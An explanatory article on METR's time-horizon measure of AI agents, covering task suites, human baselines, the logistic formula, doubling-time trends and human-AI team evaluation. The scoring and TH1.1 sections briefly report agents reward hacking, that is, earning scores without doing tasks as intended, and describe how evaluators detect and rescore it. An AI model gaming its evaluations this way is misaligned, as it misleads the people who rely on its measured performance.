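# Measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes and by the performance of human–AI teams

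## What is being measured when AI is assessed by task length or as part of a team?

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means testing what it can do. Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Researchers run a system on the tasks and usually report the percentage it gets right. Since 2025, two other measures have drawn a good deal of attention. One is the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The other is how well a person and an AI system perform when they work together.

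### The trouble with percentages

Much of the work on task length comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, founded in 2023 to give outsiders a credible view of what the leading models can do. Many people outside the field, including investors, now follow its chart of task lengths, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first. Developers then improve the models, and scores climb until they reach 100% or a "noise ceiling", the best score possible given the mistakes in the test. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that a better model can no longer get a better score.

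When a harder test replaces an old one, the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that an observer in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores might have guessed the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen the jump in reading comprehension that began after 2016. It adds that by 2018 language models beat humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

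*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the task-length measure, attributes part of this gap to how people build benchmarks. Many benchmark tasks are artificial and have no economic value. Test writers also often pick questions because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with humans. No single benchmark includes both questions easy enough to measure the ability of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and questions hard enough to challenge a 2025 model.

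Rein also pointed out in September 2025 that models could solve mathematics-olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Exam questions rank tasks by how few people can do them, but they don't measure how long a person has to keep going when each step depends on the last. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, questioned whether time is a fair stand-in for difficulty, since multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes about as long as solving a simple differential equation for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein accepted the example and said that METR wants to factor out expertise. He speculated that task length may then measure something closer to agency, something like the number of actions a task requires, but this is still a hypothesis.

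### Agents, scaffolds and human baselines

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, which is enough to answer an exam question. Repairing a fault in a program also requires opening files, running code, reading error messages and trying again. The software that makes this possible is called the scaffold. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and returns the result of each step to the model. A model that runs in this loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, is called an agent. Strictly speaking, every result on long tasks measures the model and scaffold together. Before the real test, METR tries each new model on a small practice set and chooses a scaffold that suits it, sometimes a commercial one such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

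The fixed set of tasks in that test is called the task suite. To measure how long the tasks take, METR pays people to do them and times each attempt. Each timed attempt is a human baseline, and the successful baselines for a task determine its length. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The work was done mostly by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The researchers estimated the time for tasks that had no usable baseline.

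The people timed on these tasks knew their trade but had never seen the particular project. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### What a one-hour time horizon means

The time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, which is 50% unless otherwise specified. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures across the whole suite of tasks. An agent with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

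An AI agent's time horizon is the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that it can replace with even odds of success. Readers often mistake this figure for the time that an AI can work unattended, and one of the paper's main authors put this misreading first on his list of corrections in a January note for METR (2026). On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a piece of code in one go.

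A 50% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that the agent always completes half of them and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. In practice, the answer falls in between. METR looked at the agent built on GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, which had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failure therefore depends partly on the task, and a user who hands over a two-hour job that the agent cannot do will gain little from asking it to try again.

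A long task in METR's sense also has parts that depend on one another. An example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one.

### Where the idea came from

Forecasters used task length before anyone measured it. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, both at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote reports on how much computation human-level AI might need. Kwa and colleagues credit them with a framework that tied the computation needed to train a system to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would have to master. The intuition is that a learner that must wait a month to find out whether a decision was good gets few lessons, and each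 one takes a lot of computation.

People in the field disagree about when a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as humans across the board. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed replacing this yes-or-no question with a scale based on time horizon (Ngo, 2023). A system is a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t to do the job. Ngo thought that the systems of the day were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He expected time to matter because staying coherent over long periods is hard, including for humans, and because a model drifts further from anything in its training data the longer an episode lasts.

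The table sets some of his examples beside tasks of similar length from METR's first suite.

| Time a person needs | Examples from Ngo | Tasks used by Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Answer a trivia question; recognise an ungrammatical sentence | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| A minute | Answer questions about a short passage | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia (1 minute) |
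| An hour | Sit an exam; diagnose a patient | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| A day | Review a scientific paper; develop a new app | Rewrite a trading-simulation tool to run up to 30 times faster on graphics chips (8 hours) |
| A month | Found a startup; write an operating system | None: the longest tasks ran to about 30 hours |

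A commenter under Ngo's post objected that the kind of task matters as well as how long it takes a person, and the objection has persisted. The commenter compared two tasks that would each take a person a month: summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor. The commenter expected language models to manage the summary quite soon, but not the research without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that models would not master all one-month tasks at once. He predicted only that they would master them closer together in time than people without his framework would expect. Kwa and colleagues gave this prediction some support when they found that models' success rates drop steadily as the time a person needs rises. But their tasks came almost entirely from software and research, so the objection still stands for very different work.

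The paper, which METR published in March 2025, kept Ngo's unit but changed nearly everything else. Ngo asked whether a system beats most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas Kwa and colleagues asked whether an agent completes half the tasks of a given length in one field, which is a far lower bar. The version of the paper that includes o3, an OpenAI model of April 2025, puts that model's horizon at around 110 minutes, but this does not make o3 a 1-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. Kwa and colleagues' measure can be computed for both GPT-2 and o3, so researchers could use it to track progress on a single trend line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019.

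Measuring AI by task length was meant to outlast saturation, but the measure became saturated because a suite of tasks has an upper limit, even though a scale in hours does not. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

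### The human–AI team

In all of METR's original tasks the agent works alone. METR acknowledges that none of them involves an exchange with a person over several turns, and the note's author concludes that nobody can say whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with a manager's usual feedback or without any. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that real tasks are connected to other tasks and often require dealing with other people, that goals shift, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Much use of AI also involves a person who asks, checks, corrects and decides.

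A human–AI team is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, and it is measured by their joint result. This can differ from the model's own result in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose a lawyer has to find 100 risky clauses in a set of contracts. Alone she finds 70. Model A finds 80 on its own and model B finds 75, so an ordinary benchmark ranks A first. But A gives only its verdicts, which she can't check quickly, and she overrules it about as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Together they find 78. B quotes the wording behind each verdict. She catches its mistakes and adds clauses it missed, and together they find 88.

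Both models help the lawyer, since she does better with either one than alone. This is called augmentation. Only the team with B shows synergy, meaning that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The client would do better to use A without the lawyer, at least if only the number of clauses found mattered. A buyer who chose between the models by their solo scores would pick the wrong one.

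### What happened in chess

The best-known trial of such teams took place in chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. In June 1998, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, under rules he called Advanced Chess, which let each player consult a chess program during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had wiped out his advantage in calculation, so the programs had changed the players' relative strength as well as the quality of their play.

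Chess players came to call a human paired with an engine a "centaur". In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines, and grandmasters entered with strong computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers at once. Kasparov attributed their victory to their method, saying they were good at directing the engines to the positions that mattered and comparing the results. For years afterwards, technology writers cited the tournament as an example of what work would look like in the future.

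As engines kept improving, the human share of the team's strength shrank. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled the best engine at normal playing speeds was more likely to make the move worse than better, and few people in chess still thought that a human partner added anything. Human guidance remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for a move and the main federation permits engines. Almost every top-level correspondence game is now a draw, so a skilled operator has little chance to show an advantage. The evidence comes from tournaments and expert opinion, with few controlled trials, but there is little doubt that the human contribution has declined.

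It is unclear how far this carries over to other work, because chess has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and an aim that stays the same throughout the game. But chess does show that a team result applies to the AI available at the time, as the 2005 finding applied to the engines of 2005.

Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson, of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, took up the old name "centaur" in a position paper that Haupt presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The Lab's web page *AI should not be an imitation game* defines a centaur evaluation as a test that a human and an AI system solve jointly, with an explicit interface between them and an explicit scoring rule. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want evaluations to measure the team, because tests of models alone reward developers for replacing people. They were still preparing their own centaur evaluations when the Lab published the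 page.

This raises two questions. The first is what we can learn about an AI system from its time horizon when that is measured on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, with no colleague to consult. The second is when to test the human–AI team, and the history of chess suggests that the answer may change as AI systems change.

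## How is a time horizon calculated?

The curve that gives an agent's time horizon is fairly simple. Most of the difficult choices come earlier, in picking the tasks and timing how long people take to complete them.

### The tasks

TH1, the task suite used in the 2025 paper, has 170 tasks from three collections. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which METR built to cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full HCAST collection has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that reuses the public part of it. Kwa and colleagues took 97 HCAST tasks, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. They added the seven machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench, which take about eight hours each. They also wrote 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), tasks that take a person between one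 and 30 seconds.

The researchers needed tasks of a few seconds to start the trend in 2019, because the oldest models fail everything longer. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST, and the researchers gave GPT-2 a zero on the longer tasks without running it, since it cannot take in enough text to work with the scaffold. The staff who wrote the short tasks did not try any model on them until the set was complete, so they could not favour questions that models happened to get right or wrong.

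One short task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password (the answer is "credentials.txt"). A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. An hour-long example is the data-conversion script from the earlier table. One eight-hour task starts with a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, are in the wrong order. The person has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible by studying the data or retraining the model.

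Nearly all the tasks involve computers in this way, and David Rein gave AXRP several reasons. The catastrophic risks that METR worries about depend heavily on AI's skill at software, cybersecurity and AI research, and AI developers have concentrated on the same fields. A program that checks whether code works is also much easier to write than one that judges whether a story is good. Rein accepted that this focus may overstate what AI can do in other fields.

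### Timing the people

METR timed people differently for each of the three collections. For HCAST, contractors worked on the same platform as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other people. For RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so the task length is eight hours by design. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. METR's own employees did the short tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt.

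The time a person takes on a task includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that these activities took up between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of five to 15 minutes. People also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to set up a network connection.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Some people take many times longer than others, and Rein said that METR did not want one slow attempt to dominate the result. METR estimates that using the ordinary average would raise task lengths by about 25%.

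Only successful human attempts count. This excludes almost half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, where 286 of 558 succeeded, but few on the short tasks, where 236 of 249 did. To use the failures, Kwa and colleagues would have needed many more attempts at each task, enough to work out how a person's chance of success grows with time. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Some lacked expertise for the task, and others seemed to get bored. The pay also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early, so that they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

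Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after six. METR would rate it as a four-hour task, although it probably takes longer. This bias makes the AI look less capable, and it is worst on the longest tasks, where the human success rate is often below 50%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that counting the failures would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%.

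Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the baseliners, who could earn money for up to eight hours on each task. Because of the failures, the human time horizon came out at only about an hour and a half. They think this is artificially low because of the way they paid people, so it is not a fair standard for judging models.

Twenty-one of the HCAST tasks had no successful baseline, so researchers estimated their lengths from trial runs that did not follow the strict timing rules and from times on similar tasks. Rein thought that one task involving MD5, an old algorithm that condenses data into a short fingerprint, had only an estimate. The agent has to find two inputs that give the same fingerprint under a modified version of the algorithm. Few people have the background to do this, which helps explain why a timed success is hard to get.

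### Running and scoring the agents

For the 2025 paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people had. METR now makes six runs per task and limits the time and the amount of text the agent can process. Software and reviewers then look for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task as intended. The reviewers rescore any runs with reward hacking before METR calculates a horizon. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks for a new model.

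The calculation requires each run to be a pass or a fail. The short tasks and many of the HCAST tasks are already scored that way, but others are scored on a continuous scale and need a pass mark. For HCAST, the pass mark is the target the baseliners were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

Scoring each attempt as pass or fail loses some information, since an agent that almost reaches the pass mark counts the same as one that makes no progress. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They kept the pass marks because, on most tasks, averaging a score of one half is easier than matching a person half the time.

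Some task families are much larger than others. In one family, the tasks are to make crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make a small crossword is more likely than usual to be able to make a bigger one. Weighting all tasks equally would give this skill too much influence. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much.

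### The formula

METR then assumes that an agent's chance of success depends on task length in the following way:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the task length.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

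When the task length equals the horizon h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to 20.

METR already has t for every task. It has to find h and β, which it does separately for each agent by choosing the pair that makes the agent's actual results most probable. In practice, this means maximising the following sum over all tasks:

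w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

Here S is the share of runs the agent passed and w is the family weight. Until March 2026, METR's software also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) calls this a mistake in a post on its modelling assumptions and reports that fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### A worked example

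An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86 should complete about 23% of four-hour tasks. Using natural logarithms, log 60 − log 240 is −1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives −1.19, and σ(−1.19) is about 0.23.

Working backwards from a success rate of 0.8 gives the 80% horizon. σ(x) is 0.8 when x is log 4, or 1.39, so log 60 − log t must be 1.39 divided by 0.86, or 1.61. That makes 60 minutes about five times as long as t, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same steps give the rest of the curve.

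| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The general formula for the horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, β. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.77 it is about a sixth. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six for the models in their paper, so most of the slopes lay roughly between 0.77 and 1. An agent that could do half of all one-hour tasks reached 80% success, which still means failing one time in five, only on tasks of 10 to 15 minutes.

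In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled about every 204 days and the 50% horizon about every 207 days. This agreement adds less support than two independent measurements would, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable values. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything.

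The method stops being useful at 99%. The example puts the 99% horizon at 17 seconds, but TH1 has few tasks near that length. Most of its short tasks take between two and 15 seconds, and HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes, so the estimate comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve. Telling a 99% success rate from 97% also takes many different tasks, because failures are so rare. METR thinks it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than it has in the entire suite. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of errors. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

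### How it differs from an exam

The formula adapts item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for predicting whether a person will answer a test question correctly. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as p = σ(b(a − d)), where a is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty and b is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Testers usually estimate ability and difficulty together from the results, so a question counts as hard if few people get it right.

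Kwa and colleagues instead fix each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. An agent's ability is then the logarithm of its time horizon, which is measured in familiar units of time. They also give each agent its own slope, whereas the exam version gives one to each question. This leaves fewer numbers to estimate, because there are far fewer agents than tasks. Because the difficulties come from human times, adding a new model does not change the horizons of the old ones.

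The drawback is that human time is the method's only measure of how hard a task is. Suppose a five-minute task defeats every agent. Item response theory would rate it as very hard, and failing it would be little evidence about any one agent's ability. METR's method still treats it as a five-minute task, so each failure lowers the agent's curve. The suite contains tasks like this. In one, the agent has to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each test of a guess counts against it. This task was among the hardest for models at its length.

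### Why the trend is more certain than any single horizon

METR estimates its margin of error with a bootstrap, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data used. It draws task families at random from the original list, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their trend. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. METR draws whole families first because related tasks tend to be easy or hard for a model together, and treating them as unrelated would make the interval too narrow.

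The interval for a single model is wide. Under TH1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, with an interval from 28 to 94 minutes. The doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. It was 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way.

The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon because the errors for different models tend to go in the same direction. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happens to include easy ones, every model's horizon goes up, which raises the trend line but barely changes its slope. The wide range of the data also helps. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, a difference of nearly 12 doublings, so a factor-of-two error in either adds or removes only one doubling. An error that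 grew with task length would be more serious, since it could change the slope. METR acknowledges that such an error could have distorted its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of its longer tasks have no human baseline.

### What changed in TH1.1

In January 2026, METR moved to a new version of the suite, TH1.1, but kept the same basic method. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 tasks and updated 53 (METR, 2026). Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to reward-hack. TH1.1 has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 short ones. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human baselines for only five of the 31.

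METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built to run the tests, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch made less difference than the new tasks did. On the new suite, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

The new estimates mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals, but some changed a lot. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, while a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Neither model had changed, so these shifts show that a horizon describes an agent's performance on a particular set of tasks. TH1.1 soon became too easy for the best models, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2, a version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*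 (2026).

### Common misreadings

People can misread the horizon as the time an AI can work unattended, and the method leads to several other misreadings.

- The horizon isn't the longest task that the AI can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it that way before describing the curve correctly. With its horizon of 110 minutes, o3 completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.
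- It isn't a limit below which people can safely delegate everything. The agent in the worked example fails one in five tasks of 12 minutes, and METR points out that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.
- It measures working time rather than calendar time. A horizon of one month means about 167 hours of work.
- It doesn't carry over to every kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.
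- A small lead over another model means very little. Given the error bars, METR sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.
- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

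## How long are the tasks AI can complete, and how fast is that length growing?

METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon of the best agents doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Kinniment and colleagues calculated the figure, published on 20 November 2026, from results on TH1.1 and the longer, more open-ended tasks of TH2. Models did worse on METR's separate tests of judgement, according to Newsroom America.

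Timing three people on one task that takes a working month would require about 500 hours of work, a fifth of all the human working time behind the 2025 paper. METR had already estimated the lengths of most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 instead of measuring them, so the top of the scale depends more and more on informed guesses.

### From two seconds to half a day

The table covers the leading models from 2019 to spring 2026. The figures with intervals for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the rounded figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee.

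| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | | TH1 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | TH1.1 |
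| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | | TH1.1 |

The January figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, so the later ones are somewhat too high. Even so, the length of tasks AI can complete grew from two seconds to 12 hours in seven years, which is more than 14 doublings.

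The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR needs tasks that a model fails, as well as tasks it passes, to estimate the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show where that limit was. Its estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. The longer tasks in TH2 address this problem, though they can't fill in what TH1.1 didn't measure.

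The 80% horizon has grown less evenly than the 50% horizon. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, on TH1, its 50% horizon was a record 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as for older models. Its 50% horizon was therefore nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models in the 2025 paper. The model had improved mostly on long tasks that it still failed about half the time. Someone who wanted to hand over half-hour jobs and rarely check them would have noticed little improvement.

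### Why there are several doubling times

Estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, mainly because researchers include different models. The next table shows these differences, and its last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (the 2025 paper) | TH1 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
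| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 before 2023, then TH1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | TH1.1 and TH2 | about 110 days | 10 times |

The starting year matters so much because progress was uneven. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to five, about half a doubling in 14 months. It then grew to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, six doublings in 18 months. A trend line that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts in 2023 because it leaves out most of the slow period.

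Switching from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1 also shortens the estimated doubling times for the same period by about a fifth, because TH1.1 lowered the time-horizon estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. TH1.1's 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which overlaps with TH1's interval of 129 to 211. But these intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs, so a shift of this size is more notable than the overlap suggests.

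The 89-day figure is the least secure. METR gave no interval for it, and all the TH1.1 trends are based on at most 11 record-setting models, with the trends since 2024 based on even fewer. The November figure of 110 days is longer, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR had since changed the suite again and corrected the horizons of recent models downwards.

Errors in the human times affect the trend much less. ErnestScribbler varied how these times enter the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A doubling time of seven months describes 2019 to 2025 as a whole well, but three to four months fits the models since 2024 much better.

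### When longer tasks are harder

All of this assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is broadly true of METR's tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time succeeded nearly every time on tasks that took people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR suggested that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

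Difficulty for AI rises less regularly with human time than METR's formula assumes. The formula treats each tenfold increase in human time as the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The flexible version also predicted results better than METR's on data left out of the fitting.

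One possible explanation is that the human times for short tasks include a lot of time not spent on the work itself, such as time reading the instructions. If a person spends eight minutes getting familiar with a task and two minutes solving the problem, it counts as a ten-minute task, but for an AI that reads instructions in seconds it is closer to a two-minute one.

The leading models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in the 2024 figures may reflect how easy that stretch was to cross. Among models beyond it, task length rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check, because it uses two models whose estimates have wide intervals, but it suggests that the faster pace did not depend on the flat stretch.

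Sometimes a task's length doesn't indicate its difficulty at all. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across other benchmarks, including questions about videos. Models answered more than half of the questions correctly even for videos about an hour long, and METR doubted that a time horizon was a suitable measure there. A person spends that hour mostly taking in material, with few steps that build on each other, and a question may depend on a single scene. Conversely, Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 16-hour horizon on software doesn't show that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

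### Horizons outside METR's suite

METR made the July 2025 comparison to find out whether software was a special case. Many of the other benchmarks had no data on how long each task takes humans, so METR used rougher estimates and warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy.

On science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200 and doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks fell in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were much shorter, often only a minute or two, but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

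A field can therefore lag far behind software and still improve as fast. If the tasks AI could complete in computer use were 1/64 as long as those in software in mid-2025, computer use was six doublings behind, or two years at four months per doubling. Driving is improving more slowly, so its gap to software widens every year. The slower pace isn't surprising, because a driving system has to cope with rare events on real roads and can't be allowed to practise by failing dangerously millions of times.

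The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, the Institute was reporting in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models had moved ahead of this trend. The next generation of models also outpaced METR's early estimate. But cybersecurity is close to software engineering, so these results are only modest support for a trend across all kinds of work.

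*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a reason to expect the pattern to be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The method works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed one.

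### Extrapolating to a month

The extrapolation takes only a few steps. Take the current horizon, count how many doublings separate it from the target, and multiply by the doubling time:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

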